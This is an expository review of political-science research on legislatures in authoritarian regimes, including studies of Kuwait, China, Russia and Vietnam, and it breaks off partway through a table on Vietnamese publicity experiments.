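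The argument also depends on legislatures restraining rulers. Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014), in *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk*, accepted that legislatures and investment are associated but noted that nobody had shown systematically that deputies could stop a ruler or reverse his actions. They separated two risks to investors. The government may seize the company (expropriation), or the company's directors and controlling owners may enrich themselves at the expense of smaller shareholders.

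The evidence on the first danger came from investors and insurers. Few surveyed investors thought that these legislatures lowered their risk, and more thought that legislatures increased the policy risk to their projects. Ratings from insurers who price cover against expropriation showed no relationship with whether the legislature contained several parties. On the second danger, however, countries with multiparty legislatures had stronger legal protection for shareholders, after adjustment for economic development, country size and openness to trade.

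Jensen and colleagues conclude that private interests use authoritarian legislatures to bargain with one another. The ruler loses little when a company law protects small investors from large ones, and he gains from the extra investment. On this account, the ruler lets deputies restrain other powerful people. A legislature can do this without ever refusing him anything, so higher investment does not necessarily mean that the legislature is checking him.

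Joseph Wright and Matthew Wilson replied with data on a more dramatic event, the nationalisation of oil. In *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* they report that legislatures are associated with a lower risk of nationalisation in most kinds of dictatorship but a higher risk in personalist ones, where one person or a small circle holds nearly all the power. If about half the countries in a sample are personalist, these opposite relationships could cancel out, and the sample as a whole would show no relationship.

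The flat line also rests on few cases. Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Supplementary material for Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, describe a replication of the earlier study with 51 observations. About 78 per cent had a legislature, leaving about 11 without one, and 55 per cent were personalist. The risk ratings ran from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.37. In a simple comparison of 40 cases with 11, a difference of less than about 0.9 points would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a test of this size would often miss a moderate effect of legislatures on expropriation. The finding about shareholders does not have this weakness because it is a positive result.

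### The legislature as a symptom

Thomas Pepinsky's objection applies to nearly all of this work. In *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013), he reviewed three leading books on dominant parties under authoritarian rule and argued that their authors had neglected where institutions come from. These institutions may be by-products of deeper political, social or economic relations. If a ruler's allies are strong enough to demand a legislature, they may also be strong enough to keep the regime together without one.

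The next table shows how this could mislead a researcher. All the figures are invented, and each example covers 200 rulers over five years. In the first example, rulers with broad support usually have a legislature and rulers with narrow support usually do not, but the legislature itself doesn't affect any ruler's chances.

| Invented example | Fell, with a legislature | Fell, without one |
|---|---|---|
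| **No effect:** broad support | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| **No effect:** narrow support | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| **No effect:** all rulers | 16 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| **Risk halved:** threatened rulers | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| **Risk halved:** secure rulers | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| **Risk halved:** all rulers | 17 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

In the first example, a researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that a legislature cuts the risk of overthrow by more than half. In the second, a legislature does halve the risk, but because threatened rulers are the ones who set it up, the totals show no effect. Pepinsky's objection therefore weakens studies that find a benefit, but it also means that a study finding no benefit does not show that legislatures are useless.

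The obvious remedy is to compare rulers in the same position. Gandhi and Przeworski attempt this using their predictions of what each ruler needed, but they are limited by the data. Their model includes the number of past leaders and the share of other countries that were democracies, but it has no direct measure of how strong a particular ruler's allies or opponents were, which matters most here. They say they are far from certain that their data capture what the theory is about.

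In *Authoritarianism* (2014), a short essay, Pepinsky supports continued cross-country research. He grants that only comparison can show which features of a regime are incidental, and that specialists too easily believe their own country is unique. But he worries that the same institution does very different things in different regimes. A dataset that records only that Kuwait and North Korea both have legislatures treats those legislatures as equivalent. He recommends identifying the main conflict inside one regime and then looking for its traces in data from that country.

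### Which coups become rarer

One way to answer the objection is to look at different kinds of threat separately. If a legislature is only a sign of a secure ruler, it should be associated with fewer threats of every kind. Sudduth and Nam Kyu Kim tested this on coups, in which people inside the state remove its leader by unconstitutional means. In a reshuffling coup, one member of the ruling group replaces another, as in Argentina in the early 1970s, when only the leaders of the junta changed. In a regime-changing coup, the plotters remove the whole group, as Libya's officers did to the royal family in 1969.

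Sudduth and Kim found that ruling parties and legislatures were associated with fewer reshuffling coups but had no noticeable effect on regime-changing coups, which made up more than 62 per cent of coups between 1946 and 2010. Their estimates for regime-changing coups were precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

Sudduth and Kim explain the difference by who has access to parties and legislatures. A minister who thinks the ruler is cheating him can complain through them, so he has less reason to attempt a coup. A colonel who wants to abolish the regime has no use for its institutions and usually holds no seat in them. Parties and legislatures may also rally supporters who would resist a coup, but Sudduth and Kim think resentment among those excluded cancels this benefit.

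This is decent evidence for the power-sharing theory, which concerns the ruler's allies, and evidence against the idea that a legislature protects a ruler from everyone. It also rules out the simplest version of Pepinsky's argument, that legislatures merely indicate which rulers are safe. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which members of a ruling group that is already content may take seats and also see no reason to plot. The legislature would then be a sign of their contentment.

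### Posts and succession rules

Meng (2020) argues in *Constraining Dictatorship* that researchers have focused on the wrong institutions. Most authoritarian regimes have a legislature and a ruling party, yet 44 per cent of their leadership changes between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful. Because legislatures and ruling parties are so common, they cannot explain much about why some regimes survive a change of leader and others don't.

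She opens with two African one-party states. Guinea under Ahmed Sékou Touré had a ruling party, regular elections and a National Assembly that met twice a year to endorse the president's laws and budgets. When Touré died in 1984, the army took over before the regime had settled on a successor, and it immediately dissolved the party and the assembly. Tanzania under Julius Nyerere looked similar from outside, but when Nyerere retired after the 1985 elections, his chosen successor took over, and the same party still governs.

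Meng attributes the difference to constitutional rules and cabinet appointments. Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and name the vice-president as successor, and its presidents kept the main cabinet posts filled without constantly reshuffling ministers. Guinea's constitution had no term limit and no clear order of succession. Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister out of his cabinet for more than half his time in office, and the defence ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average. The two cases illustrate the argument but are a weak test of it, since Nyerere could prepare for his departure and Touré died suddenly.

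Meng records whether the constitution sets out a succession order and term limits, and whether someone other than the ruler holds posts such as vice-president or minister of defence, rather than whether a legislature exists. These are easy to observe, and they vary. She reasons that a defence minister, unlike a member of a powerless assembly, gains money, followers and soldiers of his own, and that everyone can see whom to rally behind if the ruler breaks his promises.

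The same objection applies to Meng's measures, because a ruler may appoint a strong defence minister only when he has no choice. She answers that the appointment changes the balance of power whatever caused it, because the minister grows stronger in the job. This is a better answer than most defenders of legislatures can give, but it makes the order of events important, since an appointment that merely confirmed a general's existing power would look the same in the data. Term limits also depend on people to defend them. China's legislature, for example, abolished the presidential limit in 2018.

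### Measuring real power

Researchers have also measured what legislatures can do. M. Steven Fish and Matthew Kroenig scored 32 powers of national parliaments, but only for 2007. Another project covered 1960 to 2012 but recorded only the powers set out in law. *Contested or established?* uses expert ratings from Varieties of Democracy to follow 16 powers from 1900 to 2017. Six are legal powers, such as a requirement that the legislature approve treaties. The other ten concern practice, such as whether the legislature controls its own money and whether it would probably succeed if it tried to remove the head of state.

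Important powers are often much weaker in practice than on paper. Where the law allowed a legislature to dismiss the executive, experts thought it would probably succeed in only about 60 per cent of cases. They expected the executive to succeed in about 86 per cent of cases where the law allowed it to dissolve the legislature. According to the ratings, legislatures also usually gain and lose powers gradually, and weak ones tend to acquire basic and consultative functions first. A study that records only whether a country has a legislature will miss nearly all of these changes.

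*The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025, revised January 2026), compares economic growth across types of regime. It divides autocracies into personalist regimes and "institutionalised" ones, where a party, a military hierarchy or a legislature spreads power more widely. Between 1961 and 2010, average annual growth was 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Growing one percentage point faster each year for fifty years would leave a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

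The study compared each country with itself over time, because simple averages are open to Pepinsky's objection. Its model controls for permanent differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year. It also controls for income in the previous four years, because regimes often change after a slump. A move from institutionalised to personalist autocracy was associated with a loss of about 1 per cent of GDP in the first year when personalism was measured by an index of how far the ruler had consolidated power, and about 0.9 per cent when it was measured by an index of veto players. The other four measures of personalism showed no significant difference, and on three of them personalist regimes did very slightly better.

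Those six measures are only weakly correlated with one another (0.12 to 0.46), and only some classify Mao's China as personalist. Blattman and colleagues therefore conclude conditionally that wherever they find autocracy harms growth, the harm is in the personalist regimes. They find no robust gap in growth between institutionalised autocracies and democracies.

Of these measures, the veto-player index is the most relevant to legislatures. It counts the branches of government that can block a policy change and accounts for whether their preferences align. A legislature that always agrees with the ruler therefore adds little or nothing to the score, and three quarters of the autocratic country-years score zero. The result fits Wright's distinction between binding and nonbinding legislatures. An economy may benefit when someone can block a policy change, but these figures don't show that merely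 having a legislature helps.

Comparing a country with itself over time still does not remove every hidden cause. A ruler who defeats his rivals may take over their powers and frighten investors in the same year, and four years of income figures are not enough to tell which of these lowered income. Blattman and colleagues say their estimates are causal only if shocks to income are unrelated to a country's current or past regime, once the model has accounted for past income.

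### Bodies that never refuse

Autocrats get more than 96 per cent of their initiatives through the legislature, according to an earlier count that Gandhi and Przeworski cite. If that rate is typical of their sample, much of the evidence linking legislatures to long reigns comes from bodies that approve almost everything. In that case, any benefit to the ruler must come mostly from something other than rejecting bills, such as payments to deputies, information shared among allies or bills changed before the vote.

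Cross-country data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. When a regime opens a legislature, it usually creates salaries, elections, party lists, committee meetings and votes all at once, and the dataset records a single change. Cases in which a legislature refused the ruler would help, but there are hardly any to analyse, and none of the 16 indicators in *Contested or established?* counts them. The experts who provided those ratings had to judge whether a legislature would succeed if it defied the ruler. When a legislature has never tried, their answer is partly a guess, and they may have based it on the obedience that the researcher wants to explain.

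## What members receive for their votes

The best evidence that a ruler buys deputies' cooperation would be a record of each payment and what the deputy did in return. Nobody has such a record, because the people involved have good reason to hide it. Researchers have therefore measured the parts of the exchange they could see and used proxies for the rest, such as the price of oil, a company's accounts or the number of protests in a region.

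### Votes in Kuwait

In Kuwait, the emir, who is the country's hereditary ruler, appoints up to sixteen ministers, who vote in the National Assembly alongside its fifty elected deputies. He can dismiss a minister at any time, and the cabinet changed an average of five times per term, so ministers have a strong reason to vote as he wants. Tavana and York use the ministers' votes to identify the regime's position on each law. They found voting records for 3,337 of the 3,595 laws that the assembly passed between 1963 and 2016. Because the assembly sometimes voted on several laws together, the records cover 2,693 final votes, with 168,476 individual entries (including absences). The ministers split on only five of the final votes, all in 1963.

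By this measure, deputies cooperate when they vote for a law the ministers support or against one the ministers oppose. They did so in 92 per cent of the votes they cast. (Elsewhere the article puts opposition at 10 per cent, apparently because it treats abstentions differently.) Thirty per cent of the final votes were unanimous, and in three quarters of all final votes at least 90 per cent of the deputies sided with the ministers. In the remaining quarter, the ministers often faced a large bloc of opponents, and some laws passed only because the ministers could vote too.

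Deputies also passed 26 laws that the ministers voted against, about 1 per cent of the total. The most common subject was welfare or other social spending. The emir could have dissolved the assembly in response, but he dissolved it within three months of only about three of these laws.

Tavana and York then examined what leads deputies to vote with the ministers, starting with oil, which supplied 91 per cent of government revenue on average between 1993 and 2015. Kuwait has limited influence over the world price, so the government's income rises and falls for reasons mostly unrelated to its deputies. If the regime buys support, it should buy more when it has more cash. They compared votes within the same legislative term, so the result cannot come from a friendly assembly happening to sit during a boom. They also adjusted for inflation and the type of law, and in some versions for each deputy's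 usual behaviour. When oil revenue in the previous month was one standard deviation higher, deputies were 2.3 percentage points more likely to vote with the ministers. The figure was 2.8 points when they used the oil price instead of revenue.

Two percentage points amount to one extra vote if all fifty deputies turn up, but on average almost a third were absent. Deputies voting in the same month face the same oil price, so the data contain at most about 500 different monthly prices, far fewer than the number of votes.

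The result does not show whether or how the money reached deputies. Some deputies may have been bribed. In 2011 a Kuwaiti newspaper reported that someone had paid 17 million dinars, about 61 million dollars, into one deputy's bank account. The scandal led to an investigation of several deputies and helped bring down that assembly. But a government with more oil money can propose higher benefits or more housing, and deputies may vote for such laws because they like them. Tavana and York count benefits for a deputy's constituents as rents, although generous public spending is closer to a policy concession. The study adjusts for whether a law is a budget, but not for how generous the budget is.

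Cabinet seats are the other reward. Kuwait has no formal parties, but six ideological groups, among them liberals and both Sunni and Shia Islamists, contest elections much as parties would. Each additional minister from a group was associated with a 1.6-point rise in cooperation among its deputies. The minister may persuade colleagues to vote with the government, or may change laws before they see them. If ministers mainly persuaded colleagues, the effect should depend on their being in the chamber, but Tavana and York found that it did not. Cooperation was also 5.3 points higher when a law fell under a ministry held by the deputy's own group, such as a housing law when the group held the housing ministry. Tavana and York call this evidence suggestive, and it fits policy concessions better than persuasion by ministers.

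In 2008 the emir gave two portfolios, public works and municipal affairs, to a member of a Shia Islamist group. Observers expected the new minister to license more halls for Shia religious ceremonies and the group's deputies to support the cabinet in return.

These gains seem small in return for a ministry. For a group with five deputies, 1.6 points is one additional vote for the government in every twelve or thirteen laws. Even the 5.3 points would bring only about one additional vote in every four laws on the minister's own subject. The emir may not mind giving up these ministries, or he may be gaining something that final votes do not capture, such as fewer hostile investigations of his other ministers.

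Deputies from the ideological groups responded less than half as strongly to oil revenue as other deputies did. This fits the co-optation model, since people who entered politics for a cause should care more about policy and less about money. The emir also seems to take account of who wins seats, though no rule obliges him to. The share of ministers from ideological groups tended to be higher when those groups held more of the assembly (a correlation of 0.5).

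### What the Kuwaiti votes leave out

When deputies vote with the ministers, it may be the ministers who gave way. In 1996 Islamist deputies worked with the cabinet to pass a law ending co-education at Kuwait University, a change the government had repeatedly resisted. If the ministers voted for the law, every Islamist who also voted for it is counted in the data as cooperating with the regime. Some of the 92 per cent therefore reflects the government agreeing with deputies.

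A larger gap is that the data cover only laws that passed. They leave out government bills that the speaker withheld because they would have lost, and deputies' bills that ministers stopped. This affects both the overall rate of cooperation and the oil result. Suppose a government has nine popular bills, each supported by 92 per cent of deputies in any month, and one unpopular bill, which gets 60 per cent support when oil money is plentiful and 40 per cent when it is not. In a rich month the speaker puts all ten bills to a vote, and average support is 88.8 per cent. In a lean month he withholds the unpopular bill, and average support is 92 per cent. Measured cooperation is therefore lower in the rich month, even though the money persuaded a fifth of deputies to back the unpopular bill. Tavana and York still found higher cooperation in rich months, so oil money may raise support for contested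 bills by more than 2 points.

Kuwait's legislature is also less obedient than most. The government has one of the lowest success rates of any autocracy in passing its own bills, according to an earlier count that Tavana and York cite. They expect the same kind of bargaining wherever a ruler needs a legislature's approval, but a ruler whose deputies have never refused him anything has less reason to reward them for each vote.

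The emir can also govern without the assembly. Emirs suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. In May 2024 Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and he and the cabinet took over its powers. This limits what deputies can demand for their votes, because the emir can close the assembly if he would lose less by doing so than he would give up to win their support. In the data up to 2016, cooperation was often lowest near the end of a term, and in some cases it fell just before the emir dissolved the assembly early.

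### Company profits in China

Votes are much less useful for studying China's National People's Congress, where nearly everyone votes yes. In *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, Truex (2014) looked at company accounts instead. He found that more than 500 of the deputies were chief executives, and asked whether their companies did better after they took their seats.

Comparing companies with seats to all others would be misleading, because the party is more likely to want the chief executives of successful companies in the congress. Truex therefore used entropy balancing, which weights the comparison companies so that, as a group, they match the companies with seats on financial characteristics from before the 2008–2012 congress. Of all the sets of weights that achieve this match, the method uses the one closest to equal weighting, to limit the influence of any few companies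 on the result.

In an invented example, companies with seats start with an average profit margin of 10 per cent, and the only three companies available for comparison have margins of 4, 8 and 12 per cent. The simple average of those three is 8 per cent, but weights of 11.6, 26.8 and 61.6 per cent raise it to 10, matching the companies with seats. If the weighted average then falls to 8 per cent while the average for companies with seats rises to 11.5, the estimated benefit of a seat is 3.5 percentage points. The real study matched on several characteristics at once and followed the companies over time, which also removes any permanent difference between the two groups.

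Truex estimates that a seat added 1.5 percentage points to a company's yearly returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. For a company with yearly revenue of a billion yuan, the higher margin would mean another 30 to 40 million yuan in operating profit each year.

The weights can balance only what the accounts record. A chief executive who was becoming friendlier with the leadership in 2007 might have received both a seat and better treatment from state banks, and the estimate would then include the effect of that friendship. The estimate is good evidence that companies with deputies outperformed similar companies, but weaker evidence that the seat was the cause.

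Truex attributes most of the gain to reputation and less to formal influence over policy. Investors, lenders or customers may see the seat as a sign that the state trusts the deputy's company. This would make a seat an unusually cheap way for a ruler to reward people, because the money comes from others. Selectorate theory predicts that supporters who are easy to replace will receive little, but a deputy who is worth little to the ruler could still do well from these outside sources.

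Another way to value a seat is to see what people will pay for one. *The Returns to Office* (Truex 2016) describes how Huang Yubiao, a property tycoon, tried to buy a seat in Hunan's provincial congress. He gave members of the Shaoyang city congress 320 envelopes, each containing 1,000 yuan. On 2 January 2013 he received 241 of the 267 votes he needed. He demanded his money back, secretly filmed the repayments and published the story.

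At least 79 of the people who took Huang's envelopes didn't vote for him. A vote buyer needs some way to check how people voted. The emir of Kuwait can read each deputy's vote in the transcript, but a Chinese leader who wanted to reward individual yes votes in a secret ballot would have the same trouble as Huang in knowing who had cast them.

### Why deputies may be no richer

In the master's thesis *Economic Returns to Deputy Status in Authoritarian Legislatures*, Liu (2015) used survey data on individuals in China and found that deputies did not have higher personal incomes than other people, which seems to contradict Truex's result. The finding held under two standard methods of accounting for the fact that deputies are not a random sample of the population. Propensity score matching compares deputies with non-deputies who had a similar estimated chance of becoming deputies. Heckman models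 first estimate the selection process and then correct the income comparison for it.

The two studies probably cover different people. The national congress has fewer than 3,000 deputies in a country with more than a billion adults, so a random survey of 10,000 adults would be very unlikely to include any of them. Unless the survey sought out national deputies, nearly all the deputies in Liu's data must have sat in local congresses. A township seat is much more common than a national one and less likely to impress a bank or customer.

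The studies also measured different things. If a company earns another 30 million yuan and keeps it to build a factory, any stake its chief executive owns becomes more valuable, but his salary doesn't change. A survey question about income would miss that gain, along with bribes and favours, which few people report to an interviewer. Most deputies don't run a company, so if a seat helps by improving a company's reputation, a village teacher with a seat would not benefit in that way.

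Liu urges caution about the result and does not say that theories of co-optation are wrong about China. A study can also miss a real difference, particularly when deputies make up a small part of its sample. The large gains go to people who were already rich, but if Liu is right about ordinary deputies, the ruler is not buying most members of the congress system with money.

### Close elections in Russia's regions

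Close elections in Russia allow a better comparison than weighting does. When two candidates finish almost level, luck largely determines who wins, so their companies should be similar apart from the result. *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (Szakonyi 2017) uses this approach, called a regression discontinuity design, to study regional legislatures from 2004 to 2013. The data cover 2,703 firms connected to a candidate, usually because a director ran for a seat.

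According to the abstract of *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, a firm's connection to a winning candidate increased its revenue by 60 per cent and its profitability by 15 per cent over a term in office. The 15 per cent probably means 15 percentage points, because the appendix measures profitability as the profit margin and many of its estimates are around 0.15. That is several times the gain Truex found in China.

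These numbers are imprecise because few elections were close, so the finding that revenue rose is more credible than the figure of 60 per cent. Only 88 firms had a candidate in a race with a margin under 2 per cent. The estimated gain in average revenue over the term ranges from about 45 to 130 per cent, depending on how close a race had to be to be included and which adjustments Szakonyi made. In the closest races, the winners' firms started with about half the revenue of the losers' firms. With so few firms, this gap could be due to chance. He adjusts for revenue before the election, but small firms may grow faster than large ones anyway. Winners and losers were alike on nearly all the other characteristics he checked.

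Connected firms in Russia also gained in a different way from those in China. In *Politics for Profit* (2020), Szakonyi finds that they did better because they gained access to bureaucrats, not because the seat made them look respectable to lenders. The difference may come from the job itself, since a deputy in Beijing has one short session a year in which to meet officials, and the title may therefore be worth more than the access. Russian firms gained most towards the end of the term, and candidates told Szakonyi in interviews that a new deputy has a lot to learn.

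A seat was worth much less when competitors had one too. Winning a seat roughly doubled a firm's revenue when fewer than four rivals from the same industry were connected to deputies. With four or more, Szakonyi found no clear gain. This limits how many people a ruler can reward with seats, because each seat given to a steel company makes those held by other steel companies less valuable. Businesspeople already held 47 per cent of the seats in the average firm's regional legislature.

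These profits do not look like a payment from the ruler. Candidates of United Russia, the ruling party, were less likely to win the close races, so many of the winners in Szakonyi's comparison owed their seats to voters. Seats were also worth more in regions with more political competition. If the Kremlin were rewarding obedience with these profits, one might expect the largest rewards where it had the most control. A simpler explanation is that deputies profit from their access to officials, which they have however they vote.

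### Posts for opposition leaders

A party that can organise street protests can offer the regime fewer of them, as well as votes. Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that leadership posts in legislatures give Russian opposition leaders opportunities to collect rents, and that in return these leaders stop mobilising their supporters. They combined data on who held such posts in 83 regional legislatures with two new datasets on opposition protests, and concluded that giving posts to the opposition helps reduce protest against the regime.

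The study counts posts instead of seats, which makes it a better test of co-optation than a count of the parties in a legislature. A party can win seats because people voted for it, but in a chamber that United Russia controls, it usually gets a committee chairmanship only if United Russia agrees. Comparing regions of one country also avoids many of the differences that make comparisons between countries hard to interpret, since all 83 regions had the same president and the same national parties.

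Regional leaders still choose whom to reward, so the posts may look more or less effective than they are, as legislatures may in the cross-country studies. Knowing how the leaders choose would help, but Gorokhov (2025), in *Co-Optation of the Opposition in Regional Elections in Russia*, notes that existing studies contradict one another on which factors lead to co-optation.

At the national level, Russia's authorities had a broader bargain with three opposition parties that had a recognised place in the system: the Communists, the nationalist LDPR and A Just Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the authorities could ask these parties to support important laws, soften their language, avoid sensitive subjects and withdraw unwelcome candidates. In exchange, the parties got a more or less guaranteed share of the vote, some seats, one governorship each and the chance to put their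 financial backers on their candidate lists.

Szakonyi's results suggest why a backer would want that place. If a seat can raise a company's revenue substantially, a businessman has reason to fund the party that gives him one. An opposition party could then sell places on its list, and the Kremlin could keep it content without paying it directly. Others, such as the backer's competitors or taxpayers, would bear the cost when officials favour his company. Nobody has traced all these steps for a single party, so this is an inference from separate pieces of evidence.

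### Votes, quiet streets or loyalty

The next table sets out who bears the cost of each benefit and what the ruler may get for it.

| Study | What the deputy or party gains | Who probably pays | What the ruler may get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavana and York, Kuwait | Money, public spending or a minister from the same group | The treasury, and the emir when he gives way on policy | Slightly more votes |
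| Truex, China | Higher company profits | Investors, lenders or customers | Loyalty, though the study measures only profits |
| Szakonyi, Russian regions | Access to officials and higher revenue | Competitors or taxpayers | Uncertain |
| Reuter and Robertson, Russian regions | Leadership posts | The ruling party, which gives up the posts | Fewer protests |

A ruler can trade a benefit for cooperation only if he can see whether the other side has kept its part of the bargain and can withdraw the benefit if it has not. In Kuwait, the ruler can check how members voted because the transcripts record every vote by name. A Russian governor can tell whether the Communists have kept their supporters at home because protests are easy to see. In China, by contrast, company profits seem to come with the seat, and a secret ballot hides any deputy who votes no.

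The ruler could still be trading seats for general loyalty. A chief executive whose profit margin depends on his seat risks losing it if he funds an opposition movement or criticises the leadership, because the party decides whether to nominate him again. Researchers could test this by checking whether executives with seats criticise the government less than similar executives without them, and whether companies suffer when their executives lose seats after speaking out. Higher profits alone are equally consistent with a bargain and with well-connected people using their seats to benefit their companies.

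Meduza's *Gerrymandering à la russe* (2026) reports that the Kremlin pressed Russia's Communist Party to sideline its strongest candidates before the parliamentary election of September 2026. In Altai Krai, a region in southern Siberia, police had detained a Communist member of the regional assembly and her aide on fraud charges in November 2025. Security forces arrested two more deputies in February 2026, and by May they had also detained another deputy's aide, the secretary of the party's regional committee and its former chief accountant. A source close to the presidential administration told Meduza that prominent national deputies who refused to cooperate might face criminal cases too. The charges may have some basis, and the arrests do not prove that the authorities were punishing disobedience. But a Communist deputy in another region would now have to consider the risk of arrest as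 well as the loss of a committee chairmanship. A researcher who counted only the posts would therefore attribute to rewards some of the cooperation that fear produced.

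## Field experiments in Vietnam's National Assembly

In Kuwait, China and Russia, politicians or voters decided who got a ministry, a post or a seat, so it is hard to tell whether these rewards caused what followed. In Vietnam, where the Communist Party governs alone, political scientists have run experiments on serving deputies, choosing at random which ones received publicity or information. If those deputies then behave differently from the others, the cause is either the treatment or chance. The assembly does not publish individual votes, so the researchers measure what deputies say.

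### How the assembly worked from 2007 to 2011

The assembly elected in 2007 had 493 deputies, 91 per cent of them party members. Voters could choose between candidates but not between parties, with four to six people competing for the two or three seats in each district. In *Nodding or Needling*, Malesky and Schuler (2010) describe two routes to becoming a candidate. Government, party and military bodies in Hanoi nominated 165 people and sent them to stand in the provinces, often in places they had never visited. Provincial electoral commissions chose the other 711 candidates.

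Officials tried to make sure the central nominees won. On an 11-point scale of opponent strength, the top leaders' opponents rated about 1.7 and local nominees' opponents close to 5. Twelve central nominees lost anyway, all in provinces that paid more into the national budget than they received.

About 140 deputies worked full time. The 67 local deputies received petitions at offices in their provinces, while the 73 central deputies mostly ran committees in Hanoi. The other deputies came only for the two annual sessions.

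Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, treat the two kinds of public work in a session as very different in risk. In debates on bills, deputies comment on a draft and no minister has to answer. One deputy objected that a food safety bill divided inspections among five ministries. In the question sessions, which last about two days, deputies question ministers in person and partly on live television. One asked the information minister what customers could do about wrong telephone bills. The minister did not answer, and when asked again, he admitted that he had no information and appealed to the other deputies for details. The researchers classed the question as uncritical because it did not attack anyone's performance, but it still embarrassed the minister. A transport minister once resigned after failing to defend his part in a corruption scandal.

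The party had ways to limit public scrutiny of the assembly. Every week it told journalists which stories they could not cover, sometimes including sensitive question sessions. The assembly posted its transcripts online, but in files of 200 pages or more with inconsistent titles. The researchers and several assistants needed over a month to work out what each deputy had said.

Vietnam's National Assembly was close to being a rubber stamp. It had never rejected a law when the prime minister asked it in June 2010 to approve a 56-billion-dollar high-speed railway. Only 38 per cent voted in favour, 42 per cent voted against and 20 per cent abstained. This was the first time the assembly had turned down a proposal from the prime minister or the president.

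### Which deputies criticise ministers

Malesky and Schuler read the 776 questions in the transcripts of four question sessions. They classed 31 per cent as critical, meaning that the question passed a negative judgement on a minister, a ministry or the government. In May 2008, for instance, a deputy told the planning minister that only a fifth of 13,474 state-funded construction projects were complete, and asked whether indulgence and a lack of determination were to blame.

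Only 162 of the 493 deputies asked any questions. The Vietnamese call the silent ones "nodding" deputies. In Britain, 36 per cent of members of parliament asked no oral question in the 1988–89 session, but they had a chance to ask one every week.

The table gives Malesky and Schuler's estimates for the four kinds of deputy, adjusted for age, sex, education, career and province. Silent deputies count as having asked no critical questions, so most figures in the last column are far below 31 per cent.

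| Kind of deputy | Number | Questions per deputy | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, full-time | 67 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Local, part-time | 273 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central, full-time | 73 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Central, part-time | 80 | 0.9 | 10% |

Full-time local deputies differ from the other three groups, which are hardly distinguishable from one another. Among deputies who spoke at all, however, the difference in the share of questions that are critical is no longer statistically significant. The evidence is clearer that full-time local deputies ask more questions, and therefore more critical ones, than that each question is harsher.

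Deputies who had won narrowly also asked a larger share of critical questions. Malesky and Schuler then had four Vietnamese journalists rate how severe each question was, and these ratings were not significantly linked to close elections. Malesky and Schuler suggest that such deputies may be performing for their voters more than trying to change policy. Deputies from provinces that depended on money from Hanoi criticised less.

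These findings show how a regime can allow criticism without losing votes. In 2008, many deputies attacked a plan for Hanoi to annex the neighbouring province of Ha Tay, but the leadership won with the votes of deputies who had said nothing in the debate. The findings don't show that a full-time local post makes a deputy outspoken, since commissions may give those posts to people who already are.

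### Why publicity might silence deputies

Foreign donors have paid for many projects to make parliaments more transparent. In a democracy, voters who know what their representatives do can vote out the bad ones. Donors hoped journalists and campaign groups could apply similar pressure where elections are weak. Malesky, Schuler and Tran suspected that publicity would have the opposite effect in an authoritarian assembly.

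The researchers drew on the economist Andrea Prat's 2005 argument that an adviser may give worse advice when someone is watching. In a hypothetical case, 80 per cent of a government's plans are sound. A good adviser judges a plan correctly 95 per cent of the time and a poor adviser 60 per cent. The good adviser will object to 23 per cent of all plans and the poor one to 44 per cent, because the poor one objects to many more sound plans.

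Suppose an observer thinks the two kinds of adviser are equally common and sees only what an adviser recommends. The observer will put the chance that the adviser is good at 34 per cent if he objects to a plan and 58 per cent if he agrees. An adviser who cares about his reputation therefore has a reason to agree even when he thinks the plan is bad. The observer can remove this incentive by waiting to see how the plan turns out. If it fails, the chance that an adviser who objected is good rises to 61 per cent.

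Prat was mainly interested in company boards advising chief executives. Vietnamese deputies have a different reason to conform, because they need to look loyal to the party as well as competent. Party leaders may welcome criticism in private because it helps them find out what is wrong, but the same criticism on a popular website could persuade the public that the regime is divided. Malesky and colleagues therefore expected publicity to lead deputies to ask ministers fewer critical questions and give more speeches on bills, which let them show effort without embarrassing anyone.

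### The scorecard experiment

The experiment covered 463 deputies and excluded the party's top leaders. The researchers randomly selected 144 of the 463 deputies, and VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, gave each one a web page. Between January and May 2010, the newspaper introduced two deputies a day with photographs and biographies, and 59 of them agreed to an interview. During the session that followed, it posted their speeches and questions daily. A scorecard on each page showed the deputy's total speeches, questions, critical questions and questions about constituents' interests, alongside the highest, average and lowest totals. The newspaper also sent each deputy a letter to tell them that a large audience was following the page. The column had received 1.3 million page views before the session began.

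On average, the publicity had no detectable effect. Compared with the previous session, the average number of questions per deputy rose by 0.02 more among publicised deputies than among the others (standard error 0.15). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.27 questions to a rise of 0.31. The average deputy asked only 0.37 questions in that session, so this result does not rule out a large effect in either direction.

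Malesky and colleagues next tested whether the effect depended on how many constituents could see the pages, using internet subscriptions per 100 residents as a proxy. These ranged from 0.22 in rural Thai Binh to 8.63 in Hanoi. They estimated the effect of publicity as 0.271 − 0.179 × subscriptions for the number of questions and 2.799 − 1.865 × subscriptions for the percentage of questions that were critical. The first two columns of results below come from these formulas. The last two use the same method but compare each deputy with his average over five earlier sessions instead of one.

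| Subscriptions per 100 residents | Questions, against last session | Critical share, against last session | Questions, against five-session average | Critical share, against five-session average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (lowest province) | +0.23 | +2.4 points | +0.01 | +0.8 points |
| 1.3 (about average) | +0.04 | +0.4 points | −0.05 | 0.0 points |
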